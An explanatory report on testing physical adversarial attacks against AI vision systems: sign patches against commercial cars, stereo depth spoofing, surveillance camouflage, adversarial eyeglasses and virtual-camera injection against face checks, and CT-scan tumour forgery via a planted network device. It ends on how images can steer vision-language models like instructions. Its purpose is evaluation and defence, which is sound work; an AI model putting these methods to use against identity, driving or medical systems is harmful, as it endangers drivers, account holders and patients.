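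None of the inventors had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with the inventors' advice. They tested their versions on the original models, because otherwise a failure on a car might only mean that the copy was bad. RP₂ succeeded 60.5% of the time and FTE 98.7%, close to the published 63.5% and 98.8%, while SIB succeeded 84.5% of the time, well above the published 60.5%.

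The four cars were from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, the researchers name five candidates (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without revealing which four they used. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack. The researchers built each of three attacks on two surrogate models (YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN), which gave six patterns for each function and 30 combinations in total.

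They drove each car past each altered sign three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away, on the roof of a parking structure in afternoon sun. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which is before passing a stop sign and while passing a speed limit sign, where the new limit starts. Every car displayed every unaltered sign.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect in any run. The other two worked in all three runs, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against unfamiliar models. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the only car that recognised both kinds of sign. No pattern worked against that car's speed-limit function. FTE failed on all four cars, although its inventors had reported fooling an unnamed commercial car.

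The average miss rate of 6.67% hides differences between functions that matter most to a buyer. One function in this test failed every time against two of the six patterns, and the other four functions never failed. One of the two successful patterns was an RP₂ design. RP₂'s inventors had reported a transfer success rate of only 18.9%, so this product was easier to fool than the academic models. An operator can't infer the safety of one car from tests on another, or even of one function from tests on another function of the same car.

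### How a stored detection changes the odds

Wang and colleagues then investigated why the attacks did so badly. They parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these cars stored the sign and its position until they had passed it. The researchers call this spatial memorisation.

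The effect on a hiding attack is severe. The pattern has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, because one detection is enough to store it. Suppose the approach contains 20 such moments and the pattern works at each with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Then

probability of hiding the sign = 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

An attack that works 90% of the time on single images now works about 12% of the time on the car. An appearing attack needs only one success:

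probability of a false sign appearing = 1 − 0.1²⁰ ≈ 1

Even a poor appearing attack, with a 10% chance at each moment, would succeed 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰).

Frames are not really independent. Two taken a fraction of a second apart are almost the same image, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next. If the outcomes were perfectly linked, the hiding and appearing attacks would each succeed 90% of the time. The real figure for hiding should lie between 12% and 90%, depending on how much the view changes during the approach.

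Wang and colleagues turned the same reasoning into a measure that other researchers can apply without a car. They divide the approach, of length d, into n equal stretches and measure the attack's success rate fᵢ in each. A car travelling at speed v that needs time t to store a sign gets about d/(vt) chances to do so, and the hiding attack must survive them all:

system-level hiding success = ∏ᵢ fᵢ^(d/(nvt))

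For an appearing attack, the formula is one minus the product of the failure rates, each raised to the same power. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), a car that needs half a second to store a sign gets four or five chances to do so over 30 metres.

The measure sharply lowers most of the scores for the three attacks. The last two columns below give results for patterns that target the model each attack was designed for, a white-box setting that favours the attacker.

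| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models, original paper | Success on the cars | Average success per frame, white-box | Hiding success with memory, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 10% | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 10% | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0% | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP₂ shows the weakness of optimising an average. It hid the sign in every frame taken from 25 to 30 metres away but in only 10% of frames taken from 5 to 10 metres, where the sign is large and the car has its last chances to detect it.

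The formula also suggests that the rooftop test was harder for the attacker than a road would be. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the car in the test had roughly six times as many chances to store the sign. Speed would also blur the image, which could help or hinder the attack. The 6.67% was measured at 5 mph and may not hold on a main road.

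Memory can't be the whole explanation. The one car without it resisted all six patterns, and the only car that any pattern fooled did have it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if memory were the main protection. Differences between the commercial models and the surrogates probably matter at least as much. Wang and colleagues call memory only a "potential major factor", and they couldn't check because the manufacturers' software is closed.

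The prediction about false signs needs similar caution. With memory included, SIB's appearing attack scores 87.6% in the white-box setting and 64.2% against unfamiliar models, while its hiding attack scores 45.1% and 12.4%. But these scores come from academic detectors and the formula. The researchers drove only hiding attacks past the cars. An attacker who wants a false speed limit can also print an ordinary speed-limit sign, which needs no machine learning. An adversarial pattern is worth the extra trouble only if it has to look like something else to the people who pass it. (Written words that a vision-language model follows as commands are another kind of attack, which a later section covers.)

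### Misleading distance estimates

A car can detect an object correctly and still misjudge how far away it is. Some vehicles, drones and robots estimate distance with two cameras side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted:

distance = focal length in pixels × gap between the cameras ÷ shift in pixels

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 12 centimetres apart, a shift of 12 pixels between the two images means the point is 10 metres away. If the surface has stripes that repeat every 8 pixels, each stripe looks like its neighbours, so the software may match a stripe in one image with the wrong stripe in the other. An error of one stripe would change the measured shift to 20 pixels, which puts the surface at 6 metres, or to 4 pixels, which puts it at 30.

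Researchers led by Sara Rampazzi exploited this ambiguity, according to the University of Florida's September 2026 press release *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*. They projected a small, well-placed checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and an autonomous vehicle's perception system underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger a response such as braking. They found the same weakness in several sensors, in conventional matching algorithms and in neural networks.

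The release gives no success rates, and the team will present the study at a security conference in November 2026. The mechanism is still credible, because repeated patterns have long been a problem for stereo matching, and the problem isn't specific to one network. A fence or a row of identical posts could cause the same error with no attacker present, so operators of stereo systems have a reason to test for it even if they expect no attacks. They can test with a striped board, which costs very little.

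### Camouflage for a whole vehicle

Some researchers cover the entire object to avoid the weakness of flat patterns. Liu and colleagues optimised a surface pattern for a car in CARLA, a driving simulator, using views from every side, at distances of 5 to 40 metres and at elevations from level to 50 degrees. They attacked four detectors at once so that the pattern wouldn't depend on the peculiarities of one. They also blanked out random parts of the pattern during optimisation, which kept it from relying on a small area that something might block.

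They then applied the pattern to a 1:18 scale model car and photographed it from various angles and distances. The attack succeeded in 65.71% of cases against the four detectors they used as surrogates, and in 72.76% and 70.63% against two broader groups of detectors. These rates were about 10 percentage points lower than in the simulator, but they are high for a pattern that has to work from all sides on unfamiliar models.

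Tests on a model car are a useful intermediate step, but they can't establish what happens on a street. At that scale, a car is about 25 centimetres long, and a photograph from 2 metres gives it the apparent size of a real car at 36 metres, but haze, sun glare and dirt don't scale down with the car. Liu and colleagues also define success generously, as any drop in the detector's confidence below 50%. A product that reports anything above 30% would still detect a car that scores 40%. Their success rates are for detectors on single images, which is one reason they are so far above the 6.67% for the commercial cars.

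### Surveillance: time, heat and identity

A surveillance system has even more opportunities to detect a person than a car has to detect a sign. Someone who crosses a camera's view in 10 seconds appears in 150 frames if the camera records 15 frames per second. A pattern that hides the person in 95% of those frames still leaves seven or eight detections, and one may be enough to start a recording or alert a guard. Testers can learn little from a per-frame success rate unless they also know how many detections the system needs before it acts.

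Most systems also link detections over time. A tracker gives each person a number and is meant to keep it the same from frame to frame, so it can fill short gaps in which the detector fails. In their review *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) argue that per-frame tests can therefore mislead. Such tests can overstate an attack that hides someone briefly, because the tracker may recover, and understate one that rarely hides anyone but makes the tracker swap two people's numbers, so that the system attributes one person's movements to the other. A test should count broken tracks, swapped identities and false tracks, and record whether the system raised the alarm it should have raised. The next section covers face recognition, which is a separate task.

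A daytime test with one ordinary camera can't show whether an attack would work at night, when many sites use thermal cameras, alone or alongside ordinary ones. A thermal camera records heat, so a pattern printed on cloth may hardly appear in its image if the cloth is the same temperature throughout. Attacks on these cameras instead use things such as small bulbs, insulating blocks or heated clothing. To fool a system that combines both kinds of camera, one object has to work in both images. Dela Cruz and colleagues cite work showing that this is possible, but such an object is harder to design, and if it fools only one camera, the disagreement between the two is a warning that something is wrong.

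They also describe clothing that the wearer can activate, for example by heating it. The garment looks normal to cameras until then, so a test that never activates it will miss the attack. The test designer has to consider when an attacker would want to be visible as well as when they would want to hide.

In August 2026, a demonstration at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas targeted a camera made by Flock, a company that sells licence-plate readers. Bill Swearingen and the video producers Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past the camera, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). "We proved it was effective," Swearingen told the news site TechCrunch. This is his own claim, and Donut Media had not released its video of the test when TechSpot published its article.

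Swearingen's project, noRecognition, trains a model to paint patterns, tries each one on detection software and adjusts it if the software still detects the object. He says he has run about 31 million tests and can defeat all 11 open-source detectors he tried, including some used in systems associated with Flock. That makes success against the product plausible but not certain, since patterns that beat open models mostly failed on the commercial cars. Judging the claim would require knowing how many times the car passed, whether the camera logged the same car without the pattern that day, and whether the system missed the vehicle, the number plate or both. The camera still recorded the Toyota, and its pattern would be conspicuous to anyone watching the footage.

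### Views from the air

Camouflage against aircraft and drones is an obvious military use for these attacks, but the best figures here come from a simulator. In *ALLUDE*, Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) built a system that places adversarial patterns on objects in a realistic virtual city and films them along five camera paths. They sampled 100 combinations of object, weather, detector, attack method and path, and made a new pattern for each. Among the combinations in which the detector could find the unaltered object, the attack succeeded in 78% with a fixed overhead camera and 20% with a camera flying over the scene.

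They also tested one fixed pattern on one car, scoring the detector by average precision, which is 1 when it finds the car reliably and 0 when it never does. From a fixed elevated camera, the pattern reduced the score to 0 in all nine kinds of weather. In the flyover, it reduced the score only from 0.89 to 0.78.

This fits the reasoning about roads, because a moving camera collects many views and a pattern that works from one of them seldom works from all. The numbers may not hold for real drones, and are even less likely to hold for satellites or military sensors, which differ in resolution and often record other wavelengths. Still, the result gives people who rely on aerial images a reason to compare several views of the same object before concluding that nothing is there.

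### What a sound field test records

A test of an attack can be badly wrong even when its average success rate is nearly right. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) checked the common shortcut of pasting a resized and tilted copy of an adversarial pattern into an image instead of printing it. They attached printed patterns to seven objects, including three road signs, and took about 305 photographs of each. Overall, the patterns worked in 45.26% of the photographs, close to the shortcut's prediction of 51.72%.

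| Distance and angle from straight ahead | Real success | Pasted copy predicts | 3D reconstruction predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m, 45° or more | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 3 m or more, under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| All photographs | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

At close range and a steep angle, the real pattern almost never worked, while the shortcut predicted success in most cases. The shortcut also overestimated the success rate within a metre at angles of 15 to 45 degrees, but underestimated it in every other range of distance and angle, so the errors partly cancelled out. As an alternative, Yuan and Zhang reconstruct the scene in three dimensions from photographs, attach the pattern to the object's surface, and generate new views. Their method's overall prediction is almost exact, but this is also partly because its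 errors cancel out. At 3 metres or more it predicted a success rate of 42.17% when the real rate was 24.70%, and a car has to recognise a sign from much farther away than that. The method is good for choosing which views to test physically, but it can't yet replace real driving tests.

The first thing to record is therefore the result for each distance and angle, along with the speed, light level and camera. Wang and colleagues used a light meter and kept all their runs between 25,000 and 30,000 lux. This makes the runs comparable, but the results cover only bright sun.

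A test also needs a run of the same scene without the pattern. In 14 of the 100 combinations that Phute and colleagues sampled, the detector missed the object even without an attack. Counting every miss as a success would have credited the attack with the effects of the weather and the camera path. Yuan and Zhang correct for this by subtracting the failure rate without the pattern from the failure rate with it.

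Even that comparison doesn't test whether any bright pattern would work. Phute and colleagues covered their virtual car in random colours as a control. The detector found the plain car perfectly in every kind of weather, but it never found the randomly coloured one at night or in heavy fog. A published camouflage called CAMOU also reduced the score to 0 at night, so it did no better there than random colours. At noon in clear weather, neither had any effect. A field test should include a meaningless pattern of the same size and similar colours, and credit the attack only with what it achieves beyond that.

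Zhu and colleagues apply these standards more fully in their digital tests than in their physical ones. In the digital tests, they compare their pattern with plain grey, plain white and random patches, using three detectors and two sets of images. On one set, the detectors had an average precision of 50.48% with a white patch and 28.32% with their pattern, so the design clearly matters. For the physical tests, they publish photographs of selected scenes and claim high success rates without giving any counts. Readers can conclude little more than that the pattern worked in those photographs.

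The tester should also record how the whole system responds. For a car, that means the sign it displays or whether it brakes, and for a surveillance system, the alarm or the stored track. The tester should also record the detector's confidence, which helps explain a failure, and the software version, because an update can replace the model.

Finally, the report of a test should give the number of runs, because a few runs leave wide uncertainty. At 95% confidence, a pattern that fails in all three runs could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, and one that succeeds in all three could have a rate as low as 37%. Showing that a pattern works less than 10% of the time takes 29 failures in a row. Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours per car for three runs with each of 14 signs, and they estimate that 30 runs with each would take at least ten hours, during which the light would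 change completely. An operator can screen every pattern with three runs, then retest the few that matter most at the same hour on several days.

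## Checking identity and medical imaging systems

In a remote identity check, the applicant supplies the phone, and in medicine, the clinic or company that gains from a diagnosis may also supply the scan. Either can often alter the scene, alter the pixels or replace the picture altogether. By contrast, a car maker or surveillance operator owns the camera, so an outsider can only change what stands in front of it.

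### How a face check works

Face verification compares a new picture of a face with one stored picture, such as the photograph on an identity card. (Identification, by contrast, searches for a face among many stored ones.) A typical remote check has four steps:

1. A detector finds the face, and software rotates and crops it to a standard position.
2. A neural network turns the cropped face into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Training pushes the vectors of one person's photographs together and those of different people apart.
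3. The software compares this vector with the vector of the stored picture and accepts the match if their similarity reaches a threshold.
4. A liveness check judges whether a live person is in front of the camera. An active check asks the person to do something, such as turn their head, while a passive check only analyses the pictures.

A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If both have length 1, this is their dot product. Suppose, to keep the sums short, that a vector has only two numbers. The account holder's stored vector is (0.8, 0.6), an impostor's is (0, 1), and the threshold is 0.7:

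similarity = 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.60, so the system refuses

The impostor now wears something that shifts their vector to (0.28, 0.96):

similarity = 0.8 × 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.96 = 0.80, so the system accepts

The angle between the vectors has fallen from 53 degrees to 37. In evasion, a person avoids recognition by moving their vector away from the stored one. This is usually easier than impersonation because any direction away will do, while an impersonator has to move towards one particular face.

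A threshold of 0.85 would stop this impostor, but it would also refuse more of the genuine customers who took their selfie in bad light. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* describes a US government test in which setting thresholds to achieve a target false match rate was difficult in most cases. A bank should measure the false match rate on its own customers instead of relying on the supplier's setting.

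Perturbations mainly affect the vector, though someone evading recognition can also try to keep the detector from finding the face. In a presentation attack, the network correctly computes a vector from a photograph or mask of the account holder, so only the liveness check can catch the fraud. An injection attack occurs before all four steps.

### The printed eyeglasses

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues first let their attack change any pixel on a face. It worked every time on digital images and changed pixel values by only 1.7 steps on average. But printing and scanning a pattern changed its pixel values by 22.9 steps on average, which would have obscured changes as small as the attack's.

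The researchers confined the attack to a pair of eyeglass frames covering about 6.5% of the picture, where the colours could change as much as necessary. They optimised the colours over many photographs of the wearer, much as attackers do with patterns for road signs. Printing the pattern on an inkjet printer cost about $0.22 a pair.

Three of the researchers wore the frames in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera and with a neutral expression. They attacked two networks whose weights they had, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. All three evaded recognition in 80% to 100% of the photographs. One researcher fooled the smaller network only after enlarging the frames to 10% of the picture, perhaps because he was the only person in its training data who wore glasses.

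Impersonation was less reliable. The researchers drew the targets at random:

| People the network knew | Target | Target was the top answer | Target also passed a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 | A colleague | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

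The last column matters most for a bank, because a verification system accepts a face only if its match to one stored face is close enough to pass a threshold. A network that must choose among ten names will pick the target whenever the target scores highest, even if that score is low. With the threshold, the average success rate fell from 68% to 54%. The results also depended heavily on the pair of faces, so a thief who would accept any of 143 accounts can test the frames on a computer first and pick an easy victim.

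This was a white-box attack carried out ten years ago under favourable conditions, so its percentages don't measure the risk to a current product. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018) claimed to produce sturdier and less conspicuous frames. The AI red team at MITRE, an American research organisation, later mounted a physical attack on a commercial face identification service as an exercise, according to PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*.

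*FACESEC* offers a sensible list of what to vary in a test: whether the attack changes pixels or uses an accessory, what the attacker knows about the training data and the network's design, whether the goal is evasion or impersonation, and whether the attacker makes one pattern per person or one for everybody.

### Independent tests of face checks

The newest independent figures come from the Remote Identity Validation Rally, which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran at a test facility in Maryland. The rally tested face matching, document checks and liveness checks separately, and the results differ widely.

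Matching had the best results in the DHS RIVR tests. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that 16 vendors and 1,632 volunteers took part. Ten systems met every minimum threshold and five met the stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*.

Liveness checks did much worse, as Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reported in 2026. Testers measured how often each system accepted an attack as a live person and how often it mistook a genuine user for an attack. Three of the six active systems but only one of the 12 passive systems were good enough at stopping attacks. The organisers did not name the companies, though two identified themselves.

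| System | Attacks accepted | Genuine users refused |
|---|---|---|
| Paravision (passive) | 1.7% | Under 0.5% |
| Idemia Public Security (active) | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Unnamed active system | 0% | About 6% |

Of the 12 passive systems, only Paravision's met the minimum for stopping attacks. Joey Pritikin of Paravision said the results showed that passive checks are no longer the weaker option, but they show this only for his company's product.

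Even a rate of 1.7% can be too high if the attacker may keep trying. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.983¹⁰ ≈ 16%

Repeated attempts, like video frames, are not independent. The 1.7% error rate could mean that every kind of attack occasionally succeeds, or that one kind nearly always does. In the second case, an attacker who finds that kind doesn't need ten attempts. An operator should ask for the error rate on each kind of attack.

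Results varied widely between systems in an earlier DHS test. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that two active and two passive systems stopped every attack, while another system missed 88% of attacks with screens and printouts, the crudest kind. The median system missed 2%. Error rates also varied significantly by smartphone type, so a good result on one phone may not hold on another.

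The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found a similar spread in a larger test of passive software. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) ran 82 algorithms from 45 developers on stored pictures and videos. Several developers' algorithms could detect printed photographs, replayed screens and flexible silicone masks, but some other types of attack produced high error rates in every algorithm. Developers could have prepared for all the attacks, because descriptions of them were already public, so new attacks would presumably succeed more often.

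Document checks were the weakest part of the DHS rally. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only one of seven systems met the target for rejecting false documents, and a different one met the target for accepting real ones. This weakness matters more to a bank than eyeglasses designed to fool face recognition. A fraudster who puts their own photograph on a forged card in someone else's name will pass the face match and the liveness check, because they are the person in the picture.

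### Replacing the whole picture

Starting in 2018, two people in China bypassed the face check in the Shanghai government's tax system without presenting anything to its camera. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, they created a shell company, used the system to send invoices to supposed clients, and fraudulently collected $77 million.

MITRE includes the case in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, which draws on the ATLAS data, describes how the fraudsters used a virtual camera, an app that feeds a video file to other software as if it came from a real camera. They used it to play a generated video to the face recognition service, which accepted them as the victim.

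AVID files the case under "adversarial example", but this attack needed no gradient or perturbation budget. If a video shows the victim's face convincingly, the matching network is correct to report a match. The system failed because it accepted the camera signal as genuine. Anyone counting adversarial attacks in an incident database should check what each entry describes, since a label like this one can make perturbations look more common in crime than they are.

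The method still works, at least in a test environment. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) describes an exercise by iProov, which sells face checks and so has a commercial interest in publicising this threat. (KYC, or "know your customer", is the banks' term for verifying identity.) The company's red team used widely available tools, face-swap software and a virtual camera, to pass liveness checks and complete verification under a false identity.

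Testing a liveness check with masks and printouts doesn't show whether a bank is safe from injection, because masks and printouts go through the real camera. Separate injection tests now exist. FaceTec (2025), another vendor, lists laboratory tests in which its software rejected all 48 injection attacks, including fake cameras and phones simulated on a computer. Even if the company's own summary is accurate, the true success rate of such attacks could be as high as 6% at 95% confidence, and an attacker who reads the list will try a method that isn't on it.

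Attackers mostly don't need adversarial perturbations for remote checks on the applicant's own phone, because they can replace the whole image. A stolen photograph and a face-swap program are cheaper than a surrogate model, and they don't depend on which network the bank uses. Perturbations make more sense where the operator controls the camera. Someone walking through an airport can't inject a video, and a rubber mask would attract attention, but glasses with an adversarial pattern might not.

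The two methods can also be combined. Injection avoids the printing error that made Sharif and colleagues' invisible changes fail, so an attacker can add a perturbation of one or two steps per pixel and deliver it almost intact. The attacker would probably target the software that detects generated faces (a later section covers how well such detectors work), because the stolen face already passes the face matcher. A bank should therefore test injected video both with and without a perturbation, starting with the unperturbed version.

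### Who gains from a wrong diagnosis

In medicine, the people with the strongest motive to manipulate an image often have legitimate access to it. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) describes a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. American dermatologists are paid for each procedure, so an insurer might require a classifier to confirm from a photograph that surgery is necessary. A dishonest doctor would then want to control the classifier's output, and could do so without hacking into any system because the doctor takes the photograph.

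Insurers could have the opposite motive. If they must pay for eye surgery whenever a classifier finds diabetic eye disease, they save money each time it misses a mild case. A drug company gains if scans in a clinical trial appear to show shrinking tumours. One study that Finlayson and colleagues cite put the median revenue of a cancer drug at $1.67 billion four years after approval.

These scenarios assume that a classifier's output determines who gets paid. If a doctor still makes the final decision, a fraudster gains much less by fooling the software. Finlayson and colleagues presented their examples as hypothetical, and the Florida case involved no adversarial attack. An operator should therefore find out which payments or approvals depend on the model before estimating the risk.

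*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) adds motives that don't depend on a model. A person could add a small brain haemorrhage to their own scan to claim disability insurance. A political opponent could make a candidate believe they have cancer. A blackmailer could alter a few scans in a hospital's archive and demand money to reveal which ones, and the hospital would then have reason to doubt every scan it holds.

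### Small changes that alter a classifier's answer

Finlayson and colleagues built three classifiers modelled on the leading ones of the time. One detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, one a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. Each was a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on public medical images.

They ran projected gradient descent for 20 steps with a perturbation budget of 0.02, or about 5 of 255 intensity levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. For the transfer attack, they trained a second network of the same design to use as the surrogate. They also tested adversarial patches, which are conspicuous but work on any image. As a control, they made ordinary patches from the real image that the model most confidently assigned to the target class.

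| Input | Accuracy, retina | Accuracy, chest X-ray | Accuracy, skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Perturbation, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Perturbation, transfer | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Ordinary patch | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial patch, transfer | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.37% |

The transfer tests favoured the attacker because the surrogate model shared the target's design. That assumption is more realistic in medical imaging than elsewhere, because nearly all the most successful published medical classifiers of the time were fine-tuned versions of a few public networks.

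The ordinary patch barely lowered accuracy on chest X-rays, but accuracy can stay high when most patients are healthy and the model calls everyone healthy. A better measure here is the AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The ordinary patch lowered it from 0.937 to 0.539 on chest X-rays, and to 0.482 on skin photographs, so two of the three classifiers were reduced to guesswork. That might be enough for a saboteur, but a fraudster needs the adversarial patch, which made the classifiers wrong nearly every time.

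Finlayson and colleagues judged the perturbations invisible to people but didn't test this with doctors. They also point out that a fraudster could alter only borderline cases, on which specialists already disagree. A reviewer who sees nothing wrong with the image would then have little reason to suspect the diagnosis.

Medical images may be easier to attack than ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) credits this finding to Ma and colleagues' *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019). They suggested two causes. The fine detail in medical images may make a model more sensitive to small changes, and networks designed for ordinary photographs may be larger than medical tasks require. Clinics also take these pictures in standard positions with standard exposure, so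 a perturbation doesn't have to survive the changes of angle and light that defeat many attacks carried out on roads.

None of these percentages applies to vision-language models, which can describe a scan in sentences instead of choosing between two labels. Transparency attacks, such as the X-ray image that fooled Google's Bard, mainly threaten images that someone exports from the hospital's system and uploads to a general assistant. Tests of vision-language models should compare whole reports, including the urgency and the recommended treatment, because a report can name the right disease and still advise the wrong action.

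### Adding and removing cancer in a scan

Mirsky and colleagues changed what the scan showed so that it would also fool people. They used generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake images, a second tries to tell them from real ones, and both improve through this contest. ("Adversarial" here refers to the contest, not to an attack.) They trained one pair of networks to draw lung tumours and another to draw healthy tissue.

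A CT scan of the lungs can contain over 157 million points, too many for such a network to handle at once. The program therefore works on a small piece:

1. It chooses a place for the tumour, or finds the tumour to remove, and cuts out a cube of tissue around it.
2. It rescales the cube to 32 points a side and blanks out the middle 16.
3. The network fills the gap so that it fits the surrounding tissue.
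4. The program restores the original scale, adds noise to hide the blur, and pastes the cube back.

This takes milliseconds and needs no artist, so malicious software inside a hospital network could do it between the scan and the diagnosis.

Mirsky and colleagues added cancer to 30 scans, removed it from 30 and left 20 alone. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each examined all 80 scans without knowing about the attack. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added tumours and thought about a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. They missed the cancer in 94% of the patients whose scans had been altered to remove it, according to the paper's text, although its table of individual results works out at 90%.

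Every added tumour fooled an AI system that had won a $1 million contest for lung cancer diagnosis. The paper's text also gives a 100% success rate for removing tumours, but its table shows that the system still found cancer in four of the 30 patients. The radiologists and the AI made almost no errors on the untouched scans, so poor skill can't explain the results.

Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients whose scans had cancer added and 87% of those whose scans had cancer removed. These rates are rough, because each comes from three people reading five scans. With nine errors in 15 readings, the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to over four-fifths. The warning also made the radiologists suspect genuine scans.

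When the program used a simpler forgery, pasting real tumours into healthy scans without blending them in, one radiologist identified all ten fakes but also called three of ten genuine scans fake. Because the radiologist knew about the forgeries, this result should be compared with the attack's 60% success rate in the warned trial, not with success nearly every time, as Mirsky and colleagues imply. Even so, it suggests that the generated tissue made the forgeries harder to detect.

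Human review therefore protects against small perturbations but not against forged scans. If a perturbation makes a classifier report cancer, a radiologist who reads the same scan will see healthy lungs and can overrule it. If the scan is forged, the radiologist and the classifier will probably agree, which will make the false diagnosis look more reliable.

### Is getting into the hospital the hard part?

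An outsider needs access to the hospital's network to forge a scan, and someone with that access has simpler ways to cause harm, such as encrypting the archive for ransom, stealing records or editing the written report. This is a good reason not to treat image forgery as the main danger to a hospital, but it doesn't apply to the dishonest doctor or drug company, who handle the images as part of their work.

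Forging a scan can help an attacker more than editing the report. An edited report still contradicts the scan, and a second doctor may notice. If an attacker changes the scan before the diagnosis, an honest radiologist will write a report that agrees with it. Swapping in another patient's scan is easier than generating fake tissue in an image, but anatomy is distinctive enough that software can check the new scan against the patient's earlier ones.

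Mirsky and colleagues also tested how hard it was to gain access. With a hospital's permission, one of them waited at night until the cleaning staff opened the doors, then took 30 seconds to connect a Raspberry Pi, a cheap palm-sized computer, between the CT scanner's workstation and the network. They could control the device over Wi-Fi from the waiting room, about 20 metres away, and used it to intercept a scan of a medical dummy.

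The hospital's network sent the scan twice without encryption, although one of the connections should have been encrypted. Within ten minutes, the device had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members. The archive software's supplier, which had over 2,000 installations, told the researchers that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because doing so was "not common practice".

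DICOM, the standard format for medical scans, already allowed files to carry a digital signature that would reveal any later change, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a hospital archive use one. Without a signature or some other check, nothing in the file shows the radiologist that someone changed it in transit. A later section covers signing images when the camera or scanner creates them.

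The network test covered one hospital in 2019, and many hospitals may have turned on encryption since then. The objection assumes that access is difficult, but a hospital can check that for itself. Its engineers can scan a dummy, record the network traffic to see whether the images are readable, alter one copy in the archive, and see whether the radiologist's viewer gives any warning. If the viewer gives no warning, making the classifier more robust to perturbations won't help, because it would still diagnose the forged tumour.

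## Checking models that read images and act on them

A vision-language model can answer with any text, whereas the classifiers that check faces and scans can only give answers their makers listed in advance, such as "match" or "melanoma". Some products show the model's text to a user, who may take it as fact, and others run it as a command. An assessment of such a product therefore has to examine the effects of a wrong answer as well as the answer itself.

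### How an image joins the user's text

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that software converts into lists of numbers. A vision-language model also makes tokens from the picture. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes the process in PaliGemma 2, an open model from Google:

1. An image encoder called SigLIP cuts the picture into small squares and computes a list of numbers for each.
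2. Another layer converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words.
3. The software joins the image tokens and the tokens of the user's question into one sequence.
4. The language model processes the whole sequence, scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next one, adds the best to the answer and repeats.

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares 14 pixels wide, becomes 16 × 16 = 256 tokens. In symbols, the answer is

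y = fₗ( fᵥ(I), fₜ(p) )

where fᵥ encodes the image I, fₜ encodes the text p, and fₗ is the language model. Nothing in this formula marks the text as orders and the image as material to examine. Training encourages the model to treat them that way, but the software doesn't enforce it. Someone who controls only the picture can therefore sometimes steer the answer much as if they had edited the question.

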